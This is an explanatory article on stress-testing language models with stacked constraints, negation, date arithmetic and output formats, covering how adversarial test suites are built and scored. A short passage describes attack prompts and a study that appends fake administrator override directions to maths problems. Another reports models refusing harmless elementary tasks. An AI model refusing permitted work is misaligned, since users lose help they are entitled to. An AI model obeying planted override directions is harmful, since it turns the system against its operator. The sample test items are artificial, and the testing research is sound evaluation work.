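# Stress-testing frontier language models: stacked constraints, negation, time and output format

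## What stress-testing a language model means

A language model is a program that continues text, and it is the basis of chatbots, coding assistants and automated customer-service systems. Stress-testing a model means giving it requests chosen because they are likely to expose a weakness, and scoring the answers by a fixed rule. The requests can be easy for a person. In 2026, frontier models (the most capable general models available at a given date) helped make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But when Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues gave 18 current models elementary tasks in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), several failed to count the coffee mugs without steam in a picture.

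### From prompt to answer

A prompt is the text that a person or program sends to a language model. The model processes it as a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the computation, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes.

The picking is partly random, and this matters for everything that follows. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one step with a toy vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the model assigns a score *z* of 2.0 to "cat", 1.0 to "ball" and 0.1 to "car". A standard formula turns each score into a probability:

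*p*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/τ)

With the temperature τ set to 1, the probabilities are 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The software then samples one token at random according to these probabilities, so about one run in three continues with something other than "cat". Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token more likely to be selected, and a temperature of zero always selects it.

Many systems run at a temperature above zero. *DoubtLess* (2026) gives 0.6 as the recommended temperature for Qwen3 when it reasons. Even a temperature of zero does not guarantee the same answer twice. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed and still saw results vary between runs. They point to causes such as rounding in the arithmetic and changing load on the servers.

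Many current models can also generate reasoning before the answer. This reasoning consists of ordinary tokens, and the model conditions its final answer on them. Users can often set the amount of reasoning, which can change a result a great deal. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models, answered correctly in 55.0 percent of attempts with no reasoning tokens and 83.8 percent at high effort. A score is therefore hard to interpret without the model's name, the date and the reasoning setting.

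### One request, four ways to fail

A test suite is a collection of items with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. An item is one prompt together with what counts as a correct answer. Here is a prompt that could serve as one:

> A customer's kettle arrived broken. Write a reply that promises a replacement by the date ten business days after Friday 27 November 2026, ignoring holidays, and state that date. Keep the message to at most 60 words. Do not mention refunds. Return only a JSON object with two fields, "message" and "date", the date in the form YYYY-MM-DD.

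JSON is a notation that lets programs exchange data as named fields with values. Each requirement in the prompt is a constraint. This answer meets them all:

```
{"message": "Thank you for writing to us about the faulty kettle. A replacement will reach you by Friday 11 December 2026. Please keep the old kettle until then, because our courier will collect it.", "date": "2026-12-11"}
```

The first business day after the start date is Monday 30 November, the fifth is Friday 4 December and the tenth is Friday 11 December. The message has 33 words.

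A verifier, a program that uses fixed rules to decide whether an answer meets a constraint, can check this without a person. It can read the JSON, count the words, search for "refund" and compare the date with the right one. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) scores each check in its benchmark of business tasks as 1 or 0 and multiplies the scores, so one failed check fails the whole task. Some constraints are hard to check with fixed rules. For example, a simple search for "refund" would wrongly pass a message that offers "your money back". For such constraints, testers often use a model judge, a second language model that scores the answers of the first.

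Now the wrong answers. Suppose that the JSON is sound, the date is right and the word "refund" is absent, but the message reads:

> Thank you for writing to us about the faulty kettle, and we are sorry for the trouble it has caused you. We have checked your order and arranged a replacement, which will reach you by Friday 11 December 2026. Please keep the old kettle in its box until then, because our courier will collect it on delivery. If you have any questions, please reply to this message.

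A model that keeps to a 60-word limit when the prompt asks for nothing else may still overrun it, writing 72 words for example, when it must also meet three other constraints. Tests of stacked constraints check for this kind of failure.

Negation causes a different failure. If the prompt says not to mention a refund, the reply "We cannot offer a refund, but a replacement will reach you by Friday 11 December 2026" is short and polite but breaks that instruction, because denying a refund mentions one. A model can also misread a negation in the prompt, as when the prompt states that the customer did not ask for a refund and the model answers as if the customer had.

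A reply that promises the kettle by Monday 7 December fails the time requirement because the model counted ten calendar days, including two weekends, instead of ten working days. The sentence looks normal, so a clerk who does not count the days will send it.

In the fourth category, output format, a correct answer can fail because the model puts a line such as "Here is the reply you asked for:" in front of it. A person can ignore the extra line, but a program that expects JSON will fail to parse the reply at the first character.

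Each of these answers is nearly right, which is common among failures. Kelly and colleagues report that 40 percent of failed answers were off by one or had a single wrong element. The figure is approximate, because a model judge assigned the labels and a second judge's labels gave 32 percent.

Their suite has 52 prompts in a category for strict negative or formatting instructions, and more reasoning helped there more than in almost any other category. They also planned a category for date and calendar calculations, but no item in it passed their quality checks, so the suite's high overall scores are no evidence that models handle dates well.

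### Adversarial, but not an attack

Testers call these inputs adversarial. In computer security, and in much work on AI safety, an adversarial input is an attack, such as a prompt designed to extract instructions for making a weapon or other harmful output, or to turn a system against its operator. In a stress test, the only adversary is the tester, who looks for ordinary, legitimate requests that the model gets wrong.

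A model also fails the two kinds of test in opposite ways, by doing what the prompt asks in an attack and by not doing it in a stress test. Refusing is the right response to many attacks, but Kelly and colleagues count every refusal as an error because, they argue, a model should not refuse a harmless elementary task. Claude Opus 5.5 lost marks for refusing in 1.6 percent of its attempts.

Published usage is looser than this. Khandelwal (2026), in *AdversaBench*, applies "red-teaming", a common name for mock attacks, to a study of reasoning, instruction-following and tool use. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered 100 school mathematics problems in seven ways, one of which was to append conflicting directions. These range in strength from directions with words like "perhaps" to imitations of an administrator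 ordering an override. This is a borderline case because the mathematics problem stays legitimate, but the strongest directions use a technique borrowed from attackers. All four models in the study fell below 80 percent of their normal accuracy at some level of strength. They were small or older models (o4-mini, gemini-2.5-flash, gpt-4o-mini and phi4-mini), so the result is weak evidence about frontier models in late 2026.

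A stress test also differs from a benchmark of typical work in how its items are selected. Kelly and colleagues admitted a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They then asked four people to solve it without tools and kept it only if three or more succeeded. Individual human answers to the remaining prompts were right 90.8 percent of the time. Li and colleagues, by contrast, wrote 507 tasks around recurring business scenarios such as order changes, insurance claims and IT requests. They removed broken or ambiguous tasks but did not require that a model fail.

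The scores therefore measure different things. A model that fails a tenth of the items in a stress test will not necessarily fail a tenth of everyday requests, because the testers removed the easy items. The test shows that a weakness exists and under what conditions it appears. A benchmark of typical work comes closer to estimating how often models fail in use, though the one by Li and colleagues relies on synthetic records and a simulated customer.

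### Capability and reliability

A model is capable of a task if it can succeed at it, and reliable if it succeeds every time someone repeats or rewords the request. Sampling is one reason a capable model can be unreliable. Suppose a model gets the date in the kettle reply right nine times in ten. Anyone who tries it ten times will almost certainly see a correct date, and may correctly conclude that the model can count business days. But the chance that ten customers all receive the right date is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent.

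Real models are more reliable on some tasks than on others. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) reports eight independent runs per model on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 69 percent of single attempts. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would have passed all eight runs on only about 5 percent of tasks. It actually did so on 44 percent, and it passed at least one run on 87 percent, so it failed every run on 13 percent of tasks and had mixed results on the remaining 43 percent.

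Models with the same average score can differ very much in how consistently they pass a task. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 each scored 29 percent on a single attempt in that benchmark, but GLM-5.2 passed all eight runs on 16 percent of tasks and Kimi K3 on none. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash on a single attempt, 44 percent to 28 percent, but passed all eight runs on fewer tasks, 13 percent to 18 percent. Which model is better depends on whether someone will check the output and try again.

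The gap also appears when testers haven't picked awkward items. On Li and colleagues' business tasks, Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5 percent success rate on a single attempt, but it succeeded on all 20 attempts for 47.5 percent of tasks. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, succeeded at least once in 20 attempts on 89 percent of tasks and every time on 11 percent.

The gap is smaller for the best models on elementary tasks, but it doesn't disappear. Kelly and colleagues grouped their prompts into sets of four close variants and estimated how often a model would get all sixteen attempts right, four at each variant. The leader, GPT-6.2 Astra with reasoning at a very high setting, was right on 97.8 percent of single attempts and on all sixteen for 92.4 percent of groups. Claude Opus 5.5 at its maximum setting trailed it by 6.6 percentage points on the first measure and 29.4 on the second. Because almost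 every model got at least one attempt right in almost every group, Kelly and colleagues conclude that frontier models rarely fail such tasks for lack of capability. That conclusion is a little generous, because about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six of its actual runs, and the data don't show that it could have succeeded on those wordings.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that a system with modest capability can also be reliable within a narrow range of work. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 as agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, and found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a problem and so varies more from run to run. The way they measured consistency may also explain part of the result. Their score for consistent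 outcomes is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate on a task, so it equals 1 whether a model always succeeds or always fails. Such consistency helps predict what a system will do, but a customer waiting for a date needs the system to succeed every time.

### Origins in software testing (history)

The approach comes from software engineering, where engineers have long tested programs by feeding in inputs and checking the outputs without looking at the code. This is called black-box or behavioural testing. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied it to language systems with a method called CheckList. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are abilities, such as vocabulary, negation and the order of events, and whose columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test, modelled on the unit test, is a batch of simple cases aimed at one behaviour. An invariance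 test changes something that should not matter, such as a place name, and checks that the output stays the same. A directional test makes a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." to a message addressed to an airline should not make the system rate the message as more positive. The tester then generates many sentences from one idea, using templates with slots for a negation, a verb and a noun.

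Ribeiro and colleagues applied the method in November 2019 to commercial systems from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that labelled texts as positive, negative or neutral. The three systems failed on 90 to 100 percent of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", and on 37 to 42 percent of those in which a present opinion replaced an earlier one. Microsoft's team, which already tested its system extensively, found many unknown bugs after a session of about five hours. Those systems produced labels, whereas current models write free text, so the figures do not indicate how a model performs in 2026. The method is still used, and the paper's caution that passing a test does not prove the absence of the fault still applies. Newer tools automate the search for failures. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) reports that a guided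 search found substantially more failures than random testing in trials on five applications built on language models.

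## How adversarial test suites are built

Testers can write new items from templates, as in CheckList. They can also transform existing questions, write questions designed to elicit a habitual answer, or use a program to search for failures.

### One family of items, step by step

A tester starts with a hypothesis that could turn out to be wrong. For example, the kettle reply that promised delivery on 7 December suggests that models sometimes count calendar days when a prompt specifies "business days". From this, the tester can predict which items a model will fail and which wrong answer it will give. "Models are bad at dates" is too vague to support such predictions.

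The next step is a template with slots:

> Today is [weekday and date]. A parcel will arrive [number] [days / business days] from today. The first day counted is tomorrow. Business days are Monday to Friday, and public holidays do not matter. On what date will the parcel arrive? Give only the date, in the form YYYY-MM-DD.

Two start dates, two numbers and two wordings give eight items, or four minimal pairs. The items in a minimal pair differ in only one feature, so the tester can trace a difference in the answers to that feature. Here the feature is the word "business". Both versions include the definition of business days, because otherwise they would differ by a whole sentence.

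| Start date | Number | Answer for "days" | Answer for "business days" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 30 November 2026 | 3 | 2026-12-03 | 2026-12-03 |
| Monday 30 November 2026 | 8 | 2026-12-08 | 2026-12-10 |
| Thursday 3 December 2026 | 3 | 2026-12-06 | 2026-12-08 |
| Thursday 3 December 2026 | 8 | 2026-12-11 | 2026-12-15 |

The pair in the top row is a control. No weekend falls between Monday and Thursday, so a model that ignores the word "business" still gets both items right. In the other rows, such a model gives the "days" answer to the "business days" question. A model that gets both columns wrong has a wider problem with dates that the hypothesis doesn't explain.

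The tester then checks that each item has one correct answer, preferably by two independent methods. A program can step through the calendar and count only Mondays to Fridays. A formula gives the same result. If *w* is the weekday of the start date, from 0 for Monday to 4 for Friday, then *n* business days take *n* + 2⌊(*w* + *n*)/5⌋ calendar days, where the brackets mean rounding down. For Thursday 3 December and eight business days, this is 8 + 2⌊11/5⌋ = 12, so the answer is 15 December. Both methods can rest on the same misreading of the question, so people should try the items as well. Without the sentence about tomorrow, a careful person could count today as the first day and arrive at 14 December.

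Testers have to fix the scoring rule before running the models, because they can easily bend it once they have seen the answers. If a model replies "8 December 2026" to the third "business days" item, the date is right but the notation is wrong. Since the hypothesis is about counting, the verifier should accept a date in any common notation and record the notation separately. It should also record which wrong date a model gives, because 6 December supports the hypothesis, while 7 December points to a different mistake.

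A pilot is a small trial on a few models, with several runs per item to catch occasional failures. The tester reads every failed answer, since some will expose a flaw in the question. If the models pass everything, the tester can abandon the hypothesis or make the whole template harder, for example by using larger numbers or putting the question inside a long email. Dropping only the items that the models passed changes what the final score means.

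Finally, the tester keeps some types of item unpublished. Withholding only a few dates would help little, because anyone with the template can generate thousands of similar items and train a model on them. The tester could instead withhold a variant that counts backwards from a deadline, or one set in an office whose weekend is Friday and Saturday. If a model does well on the public type and badly on these, it has probably learned the template.

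Programs can generate much larger families of test items in the same way. The Constraint Saturation Evaluation, which tests stacked instructions, has such a program, and other suites alter each item by graded amounts.

### Transforming existing questions

Good questions are expensive to write, so some testers reuse old ones. Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, present LogiHard, a method that turns an ordinary multiple-choice question into a harder one by fixed rules. It needs a question with four options, one of them correct. The four options become numbered statements. If II was the correct option, LogiHard treats II as true and the other three as false, and generates new options from them:

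| New option | Type | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Only II | exactness | true |
| II or IV | disjunction | true |
| Not III | negation | true |
| Not I and not III | compound negation | true |
| Only IV | exactness | false |
| I or III | disjunction | false |
| Not II | negation | false |
| None of the four | compound negation | false |

In the item, the model sees a shuffled selection of these and must choose all that are correct. The new answer follows from the old one, so no person has to work it out. The method also gives some control over difficulty, since the easiest level uses only exactness and the hardest adds compound negations.

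Liu and colleagues collected 6,235 questions from examinations such as the Chinese civil service test and the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They ranked the questions by features of the model Kimi K2.5's reasoning on them, such as how often it changed direction with words like "Wait", and kept the top 2,000. They transformed 539 of these and left the other 1,461 unchanged.

The twelve models tested included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models had overtaken by late 2026. On the full set of original questions, every model scored between 78.5 and 83 percent. Shuffling the options, or replacing the correct one with "None of the Above", made little difference. On hard questions alone, the models scored 52 to 74 percent on untransformed items and 5 to 38 percent on transformed ones. The drop ranged from 26 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 56 for DeepSeek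 V3.2. The abstract gives 31 as the smallest drop, which doesn't match the scores in the paper. The scores of thirty graduate-level volunteers fell only from 84 to 79.5 percent.

There is clearly a drop, but its size is hard to interpret. The transformed and untransformed items came from different examination questions, so they are not minimal pairs. The test was also adaptive, with software choosing each model's next question based on its earlier answers, so the models did not all answer the same questions. Liu and colleagues correct for this by accounting for each item's difficulty when estimating ability, but they derived the difficulties largely from Kimi's reasoning rather than from how often people or models got the items right. The volunteers, by contrast, answered the same 30 questions in both formats.

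The claim that answers are correct by construction also has a gap, because it assumes that the correct option in the original question was true and the other three were false. Many examination questions ask for the *best* option instead. One of the published examples asks which statement most effectively challenges the argument that smoking and drinking may not shorten life. The keyed answer is that the groups who abstain also have very poor diets. But statement III, that smoking and drinking are major causes of deadly cancers, challenges the argument too. LogiHard treats III as false, so "Not III and not IV" becomes a correct option. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected that option because III does challenge the argument, and its answer was marked wrong. Liu and colleagues present this as a reasoning failure, even though they agree in their own commentary that III challenges the argument. They ran an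 automated theorem prover on every transformed item, but this can only confirm that the new options follow from the assumed truth values, not that those values were right.

Other failures are less likely to be the test's fault. In a puzzle about which cars may drive on which days, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out the day correctly and identified three true options in its reasoning, but returned only one, although the prompt asked for all of them. Across the models, accuracy was 31.2 percent on items with one correct option and 12.4 percent on items with two or more. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on single-answer questions teaches models to stop at the first correct option. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model differently.

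They also argue that the transformation defeats memorisation, because the old answer never appears as an option by itself. This is true for a model that remembers only the answer's letter, but one that remembers which statement was correct can use that alone to work out whether each new option is correct.

### Setting a stated rule against a habit

Another kind of item pairs a detail that usually calls for one answer with a rule that requires a different one. In an example from *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), someone wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. People usually walk short distances, but the car has to be at the car wash.

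The TrapQA test suite contains 500 everyday questions, each with two options. In one, an office scans documents and then shreds them, and a rebate form requires the original receipt for a washing machine. The buyer must choose whether to give the office the original or a copy. In another, a garage must photograph the number plate and sticker on a car before it can unlock the owner's rideshare account. The garage is a short walk away, but the owner has to drive because the car must be there to be photographed.

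The results differed greatly between models:

| Model, at default settings | Wrong answers out of 500 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 18 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 44 | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 81 | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, non-reasoning mode | 182 | 36.4% |

There were 211 questions (42.2 percent) that at least one of the four models failed. That figure is a poor measure of any single model's performance, because DeepSeek accounts for 182 of the 211 and the other three models add only 29. Testing a fifth model could raise the total but not lower it.

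Hu and colleagues started from a database of word associations, defined eight kinds of situation, such as errands that require a vehicle, and had GPT write the scenarios. Claude then proofread them, and people removed weak ones. Hu and colleagues describe no step that removed questions because models got them right, which would have raised the error rates. The final 500 questions include 289 that no tested model failed. The error rates are therefore a fair measure for this collection, but not for everyday questions, because every item contains a trap.

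Many of the 500 questions also share the same situation, which makes the set less varied than it looks. At least one model failed 49 of the 83 questions in which a machine had to be present for a test, but only 8 of the 66 in which someone had to scan a label attached to an object. A different mix of situations would have produced different totals. GPT and Claude also helped make the questions, so the comparison between model families is not entirely neutral.

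On the project page, Hu and colleagues invite the public to submit new questions, and one of their criteria for a good question is that at least one frontier model fails it. If many such questions were added, scores on the new collection would not be comparable with scores on the original 500. Hu and colleagues also warn that questions pasted repeatedly into chat websites may stop working as traps, because some providers train on users' conversations.

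Why would a model follow the habit? Hu and colleagues offer a mathematical account. A prompt activates two patterns from the training data, a tempting one and a relevant one, and under their assumptions

P(tempting answer) / P(right answer) ≳ π(tempting pattern) / π(relevant pattern)

where π is how frequent each pattern was in training. The habit wins if it was common enough. The result depends heavily on one assumption, that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the two patterns. But GPT-5.2 answered 91 percent of the everyday questions correctly, so the prompt must shift it most of the time. An extension in the appendix is more realistic. It lets the prompt multiply the weight of each pattern by anything from 1/*B* to *B*, and then guarantees that the habit dominates only if its advantage in frequency is greater than *B*². Nobody outside the companies can check the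 frequencies, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't identify frequency as the cause.

TrapQA's other half checks whether a model knows the fact needed to answer each question, a method that test builders can use more widely. Each of its 2,925 questions describes a scientist and asks which of two named people fits, with one fact that rules out the wrong one. The tester separately asks two yes-or-no probes about that fact, one for each scientist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low thinking got 23.9 percent of the main questions wrong. In 61 percent of those errors it had answered both probes correctly, which suggests that it had the knowledge and didn't apply it. Some of those correct answers will have been lucky, since a model that guesses gets both probes right a quarter of the time. When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, the error rate fell to 0.17 percent.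 This strengthens the conclusion, because the model could compare facts given in the prompt but had trouble when it needed to retrieve and compare them in one step.

### Searching for failures automatically

All of these methods need a person to guess where a model is weak. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) automates the guessing. Its program starts from questions in existing benchmarks that the target model gets wrong. It then writes new questions, tests the model on them and uses the results to decide where to look next.

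Every question gets a failure indicator, which is 1 if the target model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. A model judge, GPT-5.2, decides by comparing the answer with a reference answer. The generator, also GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, can run Python code and search the web to establish the reference answer. Each new question counts toward the probing budget, which Huang and colleagues set at 100 questions for each of five benchmarks, or 500 per target model.

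With so few attempts, the program needs a good policy for choosing the next question. ProbeLLM has two ways of writing one. A "macro" step looks at the topics covered so far and asks the generator for something different. A "micro" step takes one earlier question and changes details such as names or attributes, to see whether the model fails again nearby. The questions form a tree, in which each new question is attached to the one that prompted it. To choose which branch *v* to follow from a question *u*, the program computes

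score(*v*) = *E*(*v*)/*N*(*v*) + β√(ln *N*(*u*)/*N*(*v*))

*N* counts the attempts made through a branch and *E* counts how many were failures. The first term favours branches where the model often fails. The second favours branches the program has hardly tried, and β sets the weight of this second term. Suppose twelve attempts have gone through *u*, ten into branch A with six failures and two into branch B with one. With β = 0.5, A scores 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85 and B scores 0.50 + 0.56 = 1.06. The program tries B, even though A has the higher failure rate, because two attempts are too few to judge it. The same rule chooses between macro and micro steps.

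A list of several hundred wrong answers is not very informative, so the last stage groups them into failure modes, meaning recurring errors with a common mechanism. A model can make different mistakes on questions about the same topic, so ProbeLLM adds a short description of the error to each question before grouping them. It then converts the combined text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looks for dense clusters. For each cluster, a language model receives a few typical failures and a few at the edge, with each edge failure paired with the most similar question that the target model got right. It uses these examples to describe what goes wrong and where the problem stops.

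Huang and colleagues used ProbeLLM to test twelve models, most of them small or no longer current. Depending on the benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B got 71 to 90 percent of the generated questions wrong, and Grok 4.1 Fast got 35 to 47 percent wrong. AutoDetect, an earlier program for finding weaknesses, produced error rates of only 38 to 67 percent on the same Llama model. ProbeLLM also found more kinds of failure than the benchmarks it started from. DeepSeek V3.2's failures formed 10 clusters with ProbeLLM and 4 on the existing benchmarks. Each question cost less than ten cents.

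In a separate comparison of model generations, GPT-3.5 Turbo had an average error rate of 75 percent and 16 clusters, while GPT-5.2 had an average error rate of 29 percent and 5 clusters. The number of clusters for a given model can vary, though. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the questions, GPT-5.2 had 10 clusters and an error rate of 32 percent. When the much weaker Llama 3.3 70B wrote them, the error rate was 46 percent. Huang and colleagues take such results as evidence that the method works with any generator, but a weaker generator may also write more faulty questions. Across the five target models for which they report it, between 32 and 51 percent of failures belonged to no cluster.

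An automatic search also cannot tell whether a failure is due to the model or to a bad question. Human reviewers found that about 94 percent of the reference answers were correct. If the other 6 percent were spread evenly and GPT-5.2 answered those questions correctly, they would account for about a fifth of its recorded failures. The real share could be higher, because a question with a wrong reference answer looks like a promising branch, and the program may write more questions like it.

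### The effect of keeping only the failures

People wrote adversarial tests before programs did. For Adversarial NLI, a 2019 dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, researchers asked crowd workers to write examples until a live model got one wrong. Other people checked the examples, then the researchers trained a stronger model and repeated the process, for three rounds in all. Dynabench, which Facebook launched in 2020, offered the same method on a public website. Tests built this way get harder as models improve, but their scores depend on the model that the writers were trying to beat.

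Suppose testers write 1,000 candidate questions, run model A on them once and keep only the 50 that it fails. Model A then scores 0 percent on the finished suite, although it got 95 percent of the candidates right. A reader who sees only the suite score may conclude that the model can't do the task at all.

Even the score of 0 percent may rise on a second run. Imagine that model A always fails 20 of the candidates, fails another 300 one time in ten, and always passes the remaining 680. On average, one run produces 20 + 30 = 50 failures. If the testers run the model again on those 50 questions, it will still fail the 20 hard ones but pass about 27 of the other 30, for a score of 54 percent. The score rises without any improvement in the model because most of the questions in the suite were ones it usually passes but happened to fail on the first run.

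Comparisons suffer as well, including comparisons between models that had no part in the filtering. Let model B be a close relative of A, perhaps built on the same base model, and let C come from another company:

| Model | Failed, of 1,000 candidates | Failed, of the 50 kept | Score on candidates | Score on suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, used for filtering | 50 | 50 | 95% | 0% |
| B, related to A | 40 | 30 | 96% | 40% |
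| C, unrelated | 80 | 10 | 92% | 80% |

Of the three models, B scores highest on the candidate test items and C scores lowest, but C scores twice as high as B on the final suite. This is because the testers kept only the items that A got wrong. B gets many of those wrong too, while C's mistakes are mostly on items the testers discarded.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) used a series of models, one at a time, to filter easy examples out of existing datasets. Stronger filtering models made the remaining examples harder for every model. They could also change the ranking, and the filtered set could be unfairly hard for a model that shared its base with the filtering model. Shared mistakes may not be the only reason the rankings changed. On two of the datasets, nearly all scores were between 35 and 45 percent, where guessing gives about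 33, so a handful of answers could move a model several places. The models tested were older ones that labelled sentences, but the argument applies equally to models that write free text.

The choice of questions can change how closely matched models rank, even when nobody picks questions because models fail them. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) describes an experiment by Zheng and Yang, who rebuilt benchmarks from the questions that behave most alike across model families. The overall ranking stayed much the same, but nearly tied models from different families swapped places more often than on comparable random selections of questions. A large gap between two models is therefore more likely than a small one to persist when the questions change.

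Filtering questions against several models, as Kelly and colleagues did with five, spreads the disadvantage among them but doesn't remove it, because a sixth model still has an easier time. Publishing the scores on all the candidate questions beside those on the filtered suite is better. Testers can also use the failures to identify which type of question is hard, then write new questions of that type. If a pilot of the parcel questions shows that models fail mostly when the count crosses two weekends, the tester can generate 200 new questions of that type, keep every valid one, and report how many each model gets right.

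## Constraint stacking: many instructions in one request

The kettle prompt set a length limit, a date, a banned topic and a JSON format for the same reply. Testers call it stacking when a request carries several constraints and an answer succeeds only if it meets all of them. They report the per-constraint pass rate, which is the share of constraints a model meets, averaged over all items. They also report the all-constraints pass rate, which is the share of items on which the model meets every constraint, so a model can meet most constraints and still get most requests wrong.

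### The product rule

Suppose that a model meets each constraint with probability *p*, and that the outcomes are independent, so that failing one constraint makes failing another neither more nor less likely. The probability of meeting all *k* constraints is then

*P*(all *k* met) = *p*ᵏ

| Per-constraint pass rate | 3 constraints | 5 constraints | 10 constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
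| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

A model that meets each constraint 95 percent of the time will get only about 60 percent of ten-constraint requests entirely right. To get 90 percent of them entirely right, it would have to meet each constraint about 99 percent of the time. In general, meeting all *k* constraints in a fraction *t* of requests requires a per-constraint success rate of *p* = *t*^(1/*k*).

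The rule assumes that constraints fail independently and that *p* stays the same however many constraints the request contains. If ten constraints are each met 95 percent of the time, an answer contains half a failure on average. If the failures all fell in the same answers, 95 percent of answers would meet every constraint, but if no two fell in the same answer, only 50 percent would. If each constraint becomes harder to meet as others are added, success falls faster than the table shows.

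### The Constraint Saturation Evaluation

Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with the Constraint Saturation Evaluation (CSE), a test suite from August 2026. Each item asks for a short text on a topic and adds 1 to 12 constraints from a pool of 36 types. Some are simple, such as including three given words or avoiding one. Others are unusual, such as putting the sentences in alphabetical order or including a sentence that correctly states the text's own word count. A verifier checks every type, so the results don't depend on a model judge. The prompts did not ask for step-by-step reasoning, but some models generated it anyway.

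Random combinations of constraints can contradict each other, so the program that writes the items rejects combinations with known conflicts. For example, it never combines a ban on digits with a demand for several numbers written as digits. Other conflicts depend on the values, as when an item requires six sentences of at least ten words each but allows only 50 words in total, or requires a word that contains a banned letter. The program rejects about 32 percent of random combinations of four constraints and 98 percent of combinations of twelve, so the items with the most constraints come from a narrow selection. The program doesn't produce an answer that meets all the constraints, so an item that passes this check could still be impossible.

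With one constraint, the models passed 70.7 percent of items on average. As constraints were added, the per-constraint pass rate closely followed

72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1)

which means that each additional constraint cut the rate by about 8 percent of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this curve to items with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to twelve with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. At eight constraints, the per-constraint rate was 40.7 percent and the all-constraints rate 5.7 percent. At twelve they were 29.2 and 1.4 percent. The assumption of a constant *p* is therefore wrong for this suite.

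The averages combine results from very different models. In the table below, the half-point is the smallest number of constraints at which a model satisfies all of them less than 50 percent of the time. The other columns give per-constraint pass rates.

| Model | 1 constraint | 4 | 8 | 12 | Half-point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 |
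| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 80.3% | 73.3% | 50.2% | 23.5% | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 |

Twelve of the 15 models had a half-point of 3 or less, and Kimi K2.6 failed more than half of the items with a single constraint. Vasileva concludes that models stop following instructions reliably beyond five or six constraints. That is true of this pool, where the average model fails three in ten single-constraint items. The half-point would be higher with easier constraints.

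Cut-off answers also lowered some of the scores. Every model except Claude 4.7 Opus was limited to 4,096 output tokens, which long reasoning could use up before the answer was finished. Claude 4.7 Opus had 16,384, and Vasileva reports that the larger limit moved it from tenth place to second. In a later run with a changed output budget and no other help, DeepSeek V4 Pro's half-point rose from 3 to 5.

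A related problem arose when models left out the markers around the final answer, because the verifiers then scored the whole response, including any reasoning in it. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the markers properly in only 47 percent of its responses, Kimi K2.6 in 67 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 73 percent. Leaving out the markers is itself a failure to follow instructions, but it is weak evidence of how many constraints a model can handle, so the steep declines of these three models probably overstate their difficulty with stacking.

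### Are the failures independent?

A quick check seems to refute Vasileva's argument that the failures are nearly independent, and that the all-constraints rate is therefore roughly the product of the per-constraint rates. At eight constraints, the average per-constraint rate is 40.7 percent, and 0.407⁸ is about 0.08 percent. The observed all-constraints rate is 5.7 percent, about 75 times higher.

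Part of the gap comes from averaging over unequal models. If one model meets 80 percent of constraints and another meets none, their average is 40 percent, and 0.4⁸ is less than 0.1 percent. But the better model passes 0.8⁸, or 17 percent, of eight-constraint items, so the two models' average pass rate is more than 8 percent. The same thing happens in the CSE, where raising each model's rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives about 1.5 percent, three quarters of it from GPT-5.5.

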